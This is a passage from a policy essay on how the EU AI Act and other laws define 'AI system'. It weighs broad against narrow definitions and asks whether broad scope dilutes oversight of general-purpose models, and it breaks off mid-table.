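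The welfare formula is high-risk because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. From December 2027, the formula's maker would have to manage its risks, test it, keep logs and design it for human oversight. The office would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. Some duties would be lighter than for a learned model. If a high-risk system was not trained on data, the Act's data-quality rules apply only to the data used to test it.

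Both products probably fall outside the AI Act's current definition because people wrote all their rules. The exclusion makes almost no difference to the boiler maker, who would have had hardly any duties under the Act, but it denies the welfare claimant every protection the Act would have provided. Supporters of a broad definition consider this the best argument against excluding fixed-rule systems.

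The coalition had asked the Commission to state explicitly that the definition covers comparatively simple systems. It also complained that the Commission had asked only for examples of systems to exclude in its consultation. CAIDP Europe, a policy group, went further and proposed a definition that did not mention inference and would cover systems with no autonomy.

Colorado's 2026 law distinguishes the two products differently, by defining ADMT to cover the welfare formula but not the boiler controller. A broad definition can therefore protect the welfare claimant without regulating the boiler controller, but only if the law regulates decisions rather than AI.

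### What it costs to fall within the definition

Paragraph 63 omits one duty that applies to every AI system, whatever its risk. Since February 2025, Article 4 has covered everyone who provides an AI system or uses one professionally. In its original form, it required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI and understand its risks. If a PID controller counts as AI, this duty covered boiler makers and every factory with a boiler. It did not cover householders, because the Act excludes purely personal use.

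The Digital Omnibus weakened the AI literacy duty in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the old and new texts. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level of literacy. According to Recital 8 of the Omnibus, the stricter version did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones.

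The measures can depend on the staff's existing training and how they use the system. For a boiler controller, the training technicians already receive might be enough. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

A broad definition also makes companies spend time on legal analysis. The lawyers and engineers in Pisa spent about ten hours in workshops on their robotic legs without settling whether the legs were AI systems. Many companies can avoid this by first checking whether any duty would apply. If a boiler maker finds that no prohibition, high-risk category or transparency rule applies, it hardly matters whether the controller "infers" anything. This doesn't work for Article 4, which applies to any system that meets the definition. Limiting Article 4 to high-risk systems would remove most of the problem.

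Companies would still have to pay for legal analysis under a narrow definition. Renda and Engler argue that such a definition would create constant disputes, because many products combine learned models with hand-written rules. A company might have to work out which parts of its product the law covered and assess only those.

To reduce the regulatory burden in 2026, the EU changed the literacy duty and the test for safety components but kept the definition of an AI system. Supporters of a broad definition would regard this as the right way to correct over-regulation.

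Under the Omnibus, some organisations also benefit when their systems meet the definition. The new Article 4a lets providers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and they follow strict safeguards. An organisation whose hand-written score falls outside the definition would need another legal basis for the same check. In the Dutch student case, investigators had to guess students' backgrounds from their surnames. The national statistics agency later supplied better data, which showed that the bias was worse than the investigators had thought.

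## The case for a narrower definition, or for regulating without one

Critics of broad definitions disagree about the alternative. Some would limit the law to software that learns or behaves in ways people cannot readily predict. Others would leave AI undefined and write rules for particular techniques, uses or kinds of conduct. In Europe, much of the argument began with the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act in April 2021.

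### Annex I of the 2021 draft

The draft defined an AI system mainly by how people had built it. Software qualified if its developers had used a technique listed in Annex I and if it could, for objectives that humans had set, generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's list had three parts:

- machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning
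- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as knowledge bases, inference engines and expert systems
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which revises probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called the draft Act's approach a hybrid because it combined this broad definition with specific categories and uses. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

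Engineers objected mostly to the third part. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (Glauner, 2021), based on evidence to a joint session of German and French parliamentary committees, points out that any program that computes a mean uses a statistical method and would therefore count as AI under the draft. It adds that the draft covered only software, so it would have missed AI built entirely in hardware.

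The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, made the same complaint about the second part. In its report on the draft, *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) asked what software is not ultimately "logic or knowledge-based". In their simplest example, a school writes an Excel macro to check whether an applicant's postcode is in its catchment area. School admissions were on the draft's list of high-risk uses, so the school would have needed a risk management system, event logs and a conformity assessment for the macro. A small firm would have needed the same for a recruitment website that warned applicants if they lacked a licence legally required for the job.

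Barczentewicz and Mueller's other three examples are weaker: a bank's tool for finding customers' files, a chatbot that guides people around a government website, and a road-pricing system. They treat all three as high-risk because of the sectors the systems belong to, but the draft listed narrower uses, such as assessing creditworthiness or deciding who gets benefits, and a tool that finds customers' files does neither.

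The think tank had earlier estimated that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion over five years. The Commission and several academics, including Bryson, replied that the think tank had applied the cost of high-risk compliance too widely. Barczentewicz and Mueller answered that nobody had evidence for the Commission's assumption that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. According to the Commission's own supporting study, which they quoted, the true share was unknown and would depend on the definition of "high-risk". Their point is fair, but it concerns which systems trigger the Act's duties more than how the Act defines AI. Their better argument about scope is that any company within the definition would have to keep monitoring the law, because the EU could later add its products to the high-risk list.

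### How the Council and Parliament changed the definition

The Council's presidency proposed a compromise text in November 2021. In a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2022), Barczentewicz argued that both this text and the original threatened to become a law on all software. He wanted a definition closer to people's "intuitive understanding" of AI.

Member states shared the worry about traditional software, according to ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position they adopted in December 2022 covered systems with "elements of autonomy" that infer how to achieve their objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The aim was to separate AI from simpler software, according to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). The Council also limited which systems would face high-risk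 duties by excluding those unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks.

The new definition dropped the third part of Annex I, but a recital restored some of it by counting logistic regression as machine learning. *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a commentary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, called the new definition only "slightly narrower" and noted that the Commission could later specify what counted as a logic- or knowledge-based approach. The business lobby BusinessEurope (2022) commended the Council's work on the definition but was "still gravely troubled" by the Act's overall direction.

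The European Parliament's position of June 2023 also dropped the list of techniques, but its definition was close to the OECD's and did not require a system to infer anything, so its text was broader than the Council's. To exclude simpler software, Parliament relied on a recital that described AI in terms of learning, reasoning or modelling.

The final Act takes the requirement to infer from the Council's version and, like Parliament's, has no list. A recital excludes systems based on rules written solely by people. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, trace the change from a definition based on methods to one based on function, and say the OECD played a large part in it.

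The table applies three versions to some familiar software. The entries are interpretations.

| Software | 2021 draft | Council, 2022 | Final Act with recital 12 and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that computes a mean | yes, on Glauner's reading | probably no | no |
| School's postcode macro | arguably | probably no | probably no |
| PID controller, gains set by hand | doubtful | probably no | probably no |
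| Credit scorecard from logistic regression | yes | yes | disputed |
| Large language model | yes | yes | yes |

It is doubtful that the PID controller would have counted as AI even under the 2021 draft, because Annex I did not list control theory. It would have counted only if the annex's term "logic-based" covered ordinary code. For this one device, the much-criticised Annex I list might have worked better than the OECD's definition does.

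### Why learned behaviour might need its own law

The best argument for a narrower definition is that existing product law works badly for learned, opaque behaviour and reasonably well for most other software. An inspector can calculate what a boiler's PID controller will do at 18 °C from its formula, so functional safety standards suit software like this.

Nobody can do the same for the learned camera system that stops a robot arm, so the inspector can only test it. A system that misses three in every 10,000 people would still detect the person in every one of 10,000 test pictures about 5% of the time. Passing that test would also be weak evidence that the system detects workers in clothing the pictures did not include. Extra duties on training data, testing and monitoring therefore make sense for the camera system, but for the boiler controller they would mostly repeat work the engineer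 has already done.

Barczentewicz and Mueller suggest two ways to write such a law, one of which is to keep only the machine-learning part of Annex I and limit it to systems whose outputs people cannot understand or trace. This would encourage research into interpretable methods, though they accept that it would penalise systems that are reliable but unexplainable.

They also suggest defining AI by capability, for example as a computer system that can decide by itself on matters affecting its users' physical welfare. This would cover an insulin pump run by a PID controller, and perhaps a home boiler, so it does not exclude simple control software.

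Meinel and colleagues prefer to identify AI systems by "limited controllability" rather than technical complexity. This criterion is closer to the reason for having a special law, but it needs to specify whose control counts. For example, the official who wrote a benefits formula has complete control over it, but the claimant has none.

### Trivial regressions and harmful rules

A learning test has trouble with simple statistics. Suppose a school caretaker records gas use of 100 units on a day at 0 °C, 80 units at 5 °C and 60 units at 10 °C. A spreadsheet fits a line to the figures:

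gas = 100 − 4 × temperature

Both numbers in the formula come from data, so the spreadsheet has learned them in the same sense that logistic regression learns its weights. A law on learning systems would cover the spreadsheet unless the law also required a minimum amount of learning.

Poretschkin's five levels offer one way to set a minimum. If the law began at level 3, where data shape the structure of the calculation, it would exclude the caretaker's line. But the boundary below level 3 is partly a matter of degree. For example, a program might divide a scale from 0 to 100 into bands, with cut-offs only at whole numbers. With one cut-off, there are 99 options, so using data to pick one is little more than choosing from a list. With five, there are about 71.5 million, and the data in effect shape the structure.

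Level 3 also includes software that anyone can read. One of Poretschkin's examples is a small decision tree that sorts borrowers by how often they have paid late (never, once, or more than once). Poretschkin separates such explicit structures from implicit ones, which judge a new case by its similarity to old cases, without a written rule. A law limited to opaque systems could start with the implicit kind. It would still need to deal with decision trees that have thousands of branches, which are explicit but hardly readable.

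Supporters of a narrow definition can accept some uncertainty at this boundary, because the systems that most need the law, such as large neural networks, clearly fall within the definition. A more serious objection is that hand-written rules can also do harm. Glauner used the mean as an example to show how absurd the 2021 draft was, but Australia's Robodebt scheme caused its harm by computing a mean, dividing a yearly income by 26. On Glauner's reading, the draft would have covered a European version of that program, and it listed reclaiming benefits as a high-risk use. The final Act probably would not cover such a program.

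Opacity does not separate the two kinds of software neatly either, because a large set of hand-written rules can also be opaque. Meinel and colleagues use COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, to show that technically simpler software can have high-risk results. They also share the worry that companies could exploit an exclusion for rule-based software.

Barczentewicz and Mueller reply that if the concern is unfair hiring, lawmakers should strengthen oversight of hiring whether or not a firm uses AI. That would protect applicants from both bad formulas and prejudiced managers. This is a good reply, but it makes the narrow law depend on other laws that lawmakers still have to pass. Those laws might also make the narrow one unnecessary.

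### Schuett's six criteria

Schuett argues that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to set a law's scope unless they can define it well enough for legal purposes, and doubts that anyone can. The argument rests on six criteria for a legal definition. It should not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it should also be:

- precise, so that it is clear whether a given case is covered
- understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge
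- practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have
- flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

Precision and understandability have a basis in constitutional principles. EU law requires that people be able to know exactly what their obligations are. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning. Practicability and flexibility are only good legislative practice, so a law that lacks them may be poor but is still valid.

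Schuett surveyed definitions of AI from computer scientists, legal scholars and governments, including the OECD's 2019 text, and found that as a group they were over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise. Schuett considered it debatable whether they were understandable and practicable, and rated them good only on flexibility.

The table applies the criteria to the OECD's 2023 wording and to a hypothetical definition limited to machine-based systems whose method of producing outputs comes at least partly from data. These ratings are subjective, as Schuett says of the original ones.

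| Criterion | OECD 2023 wording | Learning systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | fails; covers PID controllers | fails by less; covers spam filters and the caretaker's line |
| Not under-inclusive | mostly passes | fails for a law on unfair decisions; mostly passes for one on opaque software |
| Precise | fails; "infers" has no settled meaning | better, with doubt about self-tuning controllers |
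| Understandable | debatable | passes |
| Practicable | debatable | passes for developers; harder for an inspector who sees only the code |
| Flexible | passes | debatable; would miss a new technique that does not learn from data |

The learning test is clearer than the OECD definition, but the OECD definition has better coverage. One of Schuett's complaints about under-inclusion does not apply to the OECD definition, because it does not require a system to achieve its goals. The definition is over-inclusive, but a law can make up for this by carefully limiting when its duties apply. This favours the OECD definition for a law on decisions about people, while the learning test looks better for a law on the safety of learned components.

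Schuett considers the objection that many legal terms are vague and courts manage anyway. He replies that some terms are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving the definition to courts only changes who has to solve the problem.

### Naming techniques, uses and capabilities

Schuett would start from the risk a law is meant to reduce and identify the main causes of that risk. These can be techniques such as reinforcement learning, uses such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as the ability to act on the physical world. A law might define one of these or combine several, as in Schuett's example of a law on facial recognition systems that use supervised learning for law enforcement.

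By Schuett's own ratings, all three are precise, understandable and practicable, but none passes every test. Techniques and capabilities are both over-inclusive and under-inclusive on their own. For example, a vending machine and an industrial robot can both move physical objects, but they do not pose the same danger. Uses avoid over-inclusion but can still leave out relevant risks.

Combining elements reduces over-inclusion but leaves more gaps, because a system has to meet every condition. Schuett defines supervised learning as learning from labelled examples. A police force could avoid the law in the example by buying a face recogniser trained on unlabelled pictures, though a wrongly identified suspect would face the same risk.

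A system's technique can also be a misleading guide to its risks. Logistic regression is a simple statistical method that fits Schuett's definition of supervised learning, yet Schuett thinks a recruitment tool based on simple statistics would not pose the same risks as one based on supervised learning. Poretschkin's two credit scorecards performed almost equally well, although the data had shaped one far more than the other.

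Schuett saw the 2021 draft as close to this approach because the term "AI" was an "empty shell" and the substance lay in the lists of techniques in Annex I and high-risk uses in Annex III. The Center for Data Innovation took nearly the opposite view, blaming Annex I for the draft's breadth. When the EU removed Annex I, the definition had to set the limits that the list of techniques had set, so Schuett's criticism of the term applies more strongly to the final Act than to the draft.

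### Regulating conduct

In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), Casey and Lemley doubt that a right definition of robots or AI exists. They argue that even a thoughtful definition may soon be too broad, too narrow or irrelevant, because the technology changes quickly and the line between robots and ordinary machines is getting harder to draw. Their main advice is to "regulate verbs, not nouns", meaning behaviour instead of things. Schuett quotes their example of a partly automated car, for which "what we actually need are rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior", whether or not the car counts as a robot.

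They cite laws that covered too much or too little. US vehicle safety standards assumed that only humans drive, which could exclude automated drivers even if they were safer. They say a California law on social media bots defined "bot" so broadly that a person with a smartphone might be one. *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019), an Insurance Journal column about their article, adds that the older legal term "federal interest computers" could now include refrigerators.

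Lawmakers still write such definitions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* describes a 2026 US bill on the security of walking robots that defines them as having "2 or 4 articulated limbs" for moving around. The bill would not cover a six-legged robot, even if it carried the same camera and sent the same pictures abroad.

US credit law shows that a rule about conduct can work. Since the 1970s, a rejected loan applicant has been entitled to the specific reasons for the rejection. The rule is the same for a bank manager, a scorecard and a neural network, so nobody has to decide which of them is AI. Glauner wanted the EU to take a similar approach, relying on existing rules for critical uses, such as those in health care and aviation, and adding new ones only for new uses. Glauner also thought that any new prohibition should not mention AI, because someone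 might later do the same thing without it.

### A duty trigger without a definition of AI

A law that does not define AI still has to specify who owes a duty and when. A ban on unsafe driving, for example, assumes that someone is driving. If nobody is, the law must hold the owner, the passenger or the company that wrote the software responsible, and any rule for choosing between them will probably have to describe the software. Colorado had a similar problem when it switched from regulating AI to regulating automated decision-making technology, because the new term needed its own exclusions for calculators and spreadsheets.

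The problem is greater for duties that apply before any harm occurs. A court can decide after a crash whether someone drove unsafely, but a company that must test a product and keep its records has to know beforehand whether the duty covers that product. Not every tool used in hiring needs an event log, so the law must specify which ones do.

Where a law must distinguish robots from other things, Casey and Lemley would have courts decide case by case, using six functional criteria. If a written definition is unavoidable, they want regulators, not legislators, to write it and to treat it as temporary. Linklaters suggests that the EU's definition may already work a little like the case-by-case approach, as an "elephant" definition under which people recognise AI when they see it. Such an approach is little help to a company with a borderline product, which may have to wait years for a ruling.

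A definition that regulators can update is more promising, but they must keep it current. The 2021 draft would have let the Commission amend Annex I, but critics cited by Poretschkin doubted that it could do so fast enough.

Schuett responds to the problem of triggers by arguing that narrower terms are easier to define than "AI". That seems right for "loan decision" or "facial recognition", which a court can recognise without a theory of intelligence. The argument is less convincing for a model that its developer releases for no particular purpose, because at release there is no specific use, such as lending, facial recognition or driving, for the law to name.

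## Whether broad definitions weaken oversight of general-purpose models

The dilution claim, a stronger version of the complaint about thermostats, is that a definition covering so much ordinary software weakens oversight of general-purpose models, which deserve more attention. Such a definition could weaken oversight in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| How breadth might weaken oversight | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
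|---|---|---|
| Regulators spread their staff and money too thinly | people who should be examining models spend their time on ordinary software | separate teams and budgets, or a staff shortage with another cause |
| Companies spend on classification instead of safety | model developers cut safety work as their legal costs rise | the companies with classification costs do not develop models |
| Lawmakers spend their time on disputes about ordinary software | rules on models stall while those disputes continue | rules on models pass and take effect on time anyway |

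### Who enforces the AI Act

Three kinds of authority share supervision of AI systems and models, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* explains. National authorities supervise most AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems from the same provider as their underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

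National authorities would oversee a boiler controller, if it counted as AI at all, and a recruitment tool that a German start-up built on OpenAI's model. The AI Office oversees ChatGPT because OpenAI supplies both the model and the system.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office some of this authority over systems. The exceptions listed in CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* include law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and products covered by the laws in the Act's Annex I. National supervisors therefore still oversee a bank's credit scorecard.

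### How many people supervise models

Before the August 2026 enforcement date, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reported that more than 40 worked in its AI safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Politis counts 71 people in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together, so the compliance unit probably has 30 to 35.

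*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described an expansion of 38 people at the end of July, and Politis expects about 40 posts to open during 2027. These may well be the same posts.

The think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Forty more posts would bring the two units to about 111 people, some of whom would work on other parts of the Act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted in October that the Commission was facing criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

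The AI Office probably has too few people to supervise models, but not necessarily because of ordinary software. The AI Office draws on the EU budget, while member states have to fund their own authorities. If the EU narrowed the definition of AI, most of the saved work would be at the national authorities, and their inspectors would not become available to the AI Office.

The office's other jobs are a better explanation. The European Commission lists six units in the office, with subjects including robotics, innovation policy, health and "societal good". About half of the staff work outside the two enforcement units. Moving a quarter of those people to the safety unit would add about 17 staff, which is probably more than narrowing the definition could free.

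Recruitment has also been a problem, though it has little to do with how much control software the Act covers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office, which then had just over 125 staff, still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its chief scientific adviser.

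The two kinds of work compete in a few places. The AI Office helps write guidance on the whole Act, including the definition. If three of the 71 people in its enforcement units spent a full year on whether regression counts as AI, that would take about 4% of the units' staff time. A broader definition also gives the office more authority over large platforms, though a system such as a marketplace's spam filter should rarely need its attention.

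### National authorities and products built on models

The argument that broad definitions dilute oversight is stronger at national level, because national authorities supervise the products that other companies build on general-purpose models. An authority with a handful of technical staff might have to choose between inspecting a recruitment tool based on a language model and answering a lender's questions about its credit scorecard.

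Many countries are not ready to do either. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing that found only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. A country that has not named a contact is unlikely to have many inspectors at work, though a notification does not show how many inspectors a country has or what they can spend.

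Still, an authority can set priorities by risk, and it would be odd to blame the definition for the authority's bad choices. Both the scorecard and the recruitment tool are also on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so time spent on the scorecard is not obviously wasted.

In US states, one attorney general may enforce several AI laws from one budget, which makes competition for resources more likely. But Colorado has not enacted any special duties for frontier developers, so its attorney general cannot neglect to enforce them.

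Nobody appears to have measured how regulators in the EU or the states divide their time between ordinary software and general-purpose models. Staff timesheets would be the obvious evidence. Without them, the claim about staff looks weak for supervision of the models themselves, and plausible but unproven for supervision of the products built on them.

### What compliance costs

A study for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 to set up and maintain compliance for one high-risk product in its first year. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, reports these figures but warns that such costs are hard to estimate. Barczentewicz and Mueller estimate that building the systems needed for a conformity assessment from scratch would cost up to €400,000.

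These sums are the cost of meeting the high-risk duties, although critics sometimes attribute them to a broad definition. For most systems, the only burden the definition adds is the time it takes to establish that no such duties apply.

Suppose a manufacturer has 200 software products, and a lawyer and an engineer each spend an hour reviewing each one at €150 an hour. The review costs 200 × 2 × €150 = €60,000, or €300 a product. That is a real expense for a company that may have no obligations under the Act, though one high-risk product would cost at least three times as much.

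The definition matters much more for a product that has a high-risk use but may not be AI. A small lender with a logistic-regression scorecard could face the full cost of the high-risk duties if the scorecard counts as AI, and none of it otherwise, which is why the banks care so much about the Commission's sentence on regression. But most of that cost would be for testing, documentation and human oversight, which are a kind of safety work, and only a little would be for classification.

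The lender is also unlikely to be training a frontier model. The companies that do train them know their products are AI, so they spend almost nothing on settling that question. The definition could reduce their safety work only indirectly. For example, a large technology company that sells thousands of ordinary programs might have to pay to check whether each one counts as AI, and the money might come from the same compliance budget as its safety work. This is possible, but there seems to be no study of whether it happens.

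### Studies that sorted real systems

If the definition were the main source of legal doubt, people should have trouble using it to classify actual products. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reports the best-known attempt to do so. The German initiative took 106 systems from a public library of examples, covering ten business functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. Its reviewers assessed whether each was an AI system, whether the Act applied to it, whether the Act prohibited it, and whether it was high-risk. They used the draft texts because the EU had not yet finished the law.

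| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been from 18% to 58%, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%. The share varied widely by business function. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk, while 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk. In accounting and finance, the classification of seven of the ten systems was unclear.

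The main causes of doubt listed were all in the high-risk rules, and none was the definition of AI. Reviewers could not tell, for example, what counts as critical infrastructure, when software "allocates tasks" to workers, or whether a program is a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when it fails. The boiler with a separate trip is an example of the last problem.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because appliedAI started with products that people already called AI. The sample had no thermostats, spreadsheets or tax calculators, so it cannot show whether the definition covers too many of them. The high-risk rules have also changed. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 work did not consider the Article 6(3) filter, which now removes some listed uses from the high-risk class, and that missing information about some systems added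 to the unclear cases.

The institute's later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, covered 628 German AI start-ups with 2,451 uses. A language model first classified them from public descriptions, and legal experts reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 of the companies. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use, 147 (26.3%) had transparency duties at most, and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk.

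The institute's figure of 25.4% does not refute the Commission's estimate, although the institute concludes that the estimate does not hold for German start-ups. The Commission was estimating a share of AI applications, whereas the institute classed each company by its riskiest use. A start-up with one high-risk use and three harmless ones therefore counts as high-risk. If each of the 142 high-risk companies had only one such use, about 6% of the 2,451 uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range, though the real share is probably higher.

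The study also found no difference in private funding between the risk classes so far. The funding data therefore don't yet show businesses avoiding regulated products altogether, as some said they might in interviews that Barczentewicz and Mueller had quoted. The institute cautions that the finding is only descriptive and that most of the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

### Practitioners who had to apply the definition

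Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, tested the definition more directly. They built an online questionnaire that leads users through the Act's risk classes, and 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff tried it. Researchers watched eleven of them use it on a project of their own. One project was a program that runs heating, ventilation and air conditioning in buildings.

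The people observed often found it hard to say whether their system met the definition of AI. They also struggled with the term "safety component", which means slightly different things in the AI Act and in product laws such as the Machinery Regulation.

The other 67 used the questionnaire alone. Of these, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them mentioned the question about whether an EU product law covers the system and requires an outside assessment. A user may need to know the details of some 20 other laws to answer it.

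Schnitzer and colleagues collected their data before the Commission published its guidelines on the definition, and those guidelines may have helped since. Even so, the definition gave people real trouble, and the high-risk rules appear to have given them more. The study did not record how much money this cost or whether it took time away from making the products safer.

### The 2024 consultation

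In late 2024, the Commission asked for views on the definition and on the Act's prohibited practices. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), written for the AI Office, summarises about 380 responses. Respondents rated how much each element of the definition needed clarification on a scale of 1 to 10.

- For "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", 142 respondents gave the top score and 32 the lowest.
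- For "varying levels of autonomy", 205 respondents, or more than 61% of those who answered, gave a score of 8 or higher.
- For "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", 111 gave the top score and 48 the lowest.
- For "machine-based system", 125 gave the lowest score and 37 the highest.

Many respondents wanted the Commission to exclude rule-based software, spreadsheet macros and traditional statistics, often naming logistic regression. Others feared that developers would relabel AI as traditional software to escape the law. CEPS recommended listing examples that fall outside the definition and suggested setting a minimum level of complexity for models.

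Industry organisations, AI providers and companies that use AI sent 47.2% of the responses, while citizens sent fewer than 6%. Many of the business respondents would save money under a narrow definition, so it is unsurprising that they wanted to exclude familiar software.

The consultation shows that businesses and others found the wording unclear and wanted help with it. It did not cover how much they spent on classification or what they would otherwise have done with the money. The definition does cost companies something, but the claim that this reduces spending on safety work for general-purpose models is untested. It is also doubtful, because the companies that pay for classification are mostly not the ones that pay for that safety work.

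### The Omnibus and the timetable for models

The EU has just spent about eight months revising the AI Act, largely to ease the rules on ordinary products and uses. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, according to a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it took effect in late July.

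| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems with a listed use, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The dates for the rules on models did not slip along with the others, which suggests that disputes about ordinary software did not hold those rules up. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models, order them to correct problems and fine them. While the Omnibus was still under negotiation, Lawfare noted that its delays did not directly affect these powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests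 for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

The delay to the high-risk rules had little to do with the definition. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission blamed slow implementation by member states and companies' need for time to adapt. It also tied its proposed dates to the technical standards that companies would use to comply, which were not ready. Narrowing the definition would not have made those standards ready sooner. Lawmakers also argued over which products the high-risk rules should cover and removed machinery from the rules' direct scope, but they left the definition of an AI system unchanged.

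A better argument is that lawmakers could have spent the time they gave to machinery on the rules for general-purpose models. Euronews quotes the technology lobby CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, as saying the Omnibus missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" for models with systemic risk. An advocate of stricter rules could equally say that it missed a chance to improve them. But the stated aim of the Omnibus was to reduce burdens on business, so reopening the chapter on these models might have weakened it.

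Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus made changes "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gained time. If so, the EU will have to revisit the high-risk rules before December 2027, just as the AI Office is learning to use its new powers. Different people write the legislation and evaluate the models, but the Commission's lawyers may have to help both groups.

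Earlier history also casts some doubt on the dilution claim. The 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and the Council spent much of the following year trying to narrow the definition of AI. The negotiators then added rules on models to the same bill. The argument over the definition may have taken time from that work, but the broad bill also gave them a text to amend and a system of fines to build on. It is hard to say whether the EU would have passed a separate law on frontier models by 2024 if it had not already been writing a general one.

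### Legislative time in US states

Colorado is the closest match to the dilution claim. Its legislators spent two years on a broad law they ended up replacing, and passed no general rules for frontier developers in that time. But there is little sign that they would have passed such rules if the first law had been narrower, and the definition was only a small part of the dispute.

California and New York both enacted laws on frontier developers in 2025, while Colorado was still debating consumer protection. California had enacted a broad definition of AI the year before, and its privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, so at least in California, rule-making on frontier developers and on automated decisions happened at the same time.

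Nobody seems to have measured how legislators divide their time between ordinary software and frontier models. Counting committee hours or amendments would be a start. On the dates alone, the claim that disputes over broad definitions delayed frontier rules is unconvincing for the EU and California. For Colorado, it depends on a guess about what legislators would otherwise have done.

Broad laws may threaten frontier rules more through the opposition they provoke. Complaints about state laws on everyday software helped build support for federal pre-emption. If the Senate had kept the moratorium that the House passed in 2025, a backlash driven largely by laws like Colorado's could have stopped California and New York from enforcing their rules on frontier developers.

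## Which frontier risks the definitions and scope rules miss

A frontier model in use is an AI system under every general definition discussed so far. Because it learned its behaviour from data, it passes the EU's inference test and would also pass a narrower test limited to systems that learn. The only exception is a file of trained parameters that nobody has connected to anything, which is a model but not yet a system. According to the European Commission's help desk for the AI Act, an AI agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, typically counts as a system because it usually has some kind of interface.

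If a law misses a danger from frontier models, the cause is therefore likely to be a duty trigger or a rule on scope.

### Duties tied to an intended purpose

In the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, a system's intended purpose largely determined whether it was high-risk. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Unlike a recruitment tool, a large language model has no such purpose.

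If a start-up had used another company's language model to build a tool for ranking CVs, the draft would have made the start-up responsible for the quality of training data that only the model's developer had seen. The developer would have had no high-risk duties. If nobody had given the model a purpose on the high-risk list, those duties would have applied to no one, however good the model was at writing malicious code.

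The EU needed more than two years to settle on a different approach.

| Text | Duties of developers of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission draft, April 2021 | none specific to them |
| Council presidency's compromise, November 2021 | none, unless they gave the system a regulated purpose |
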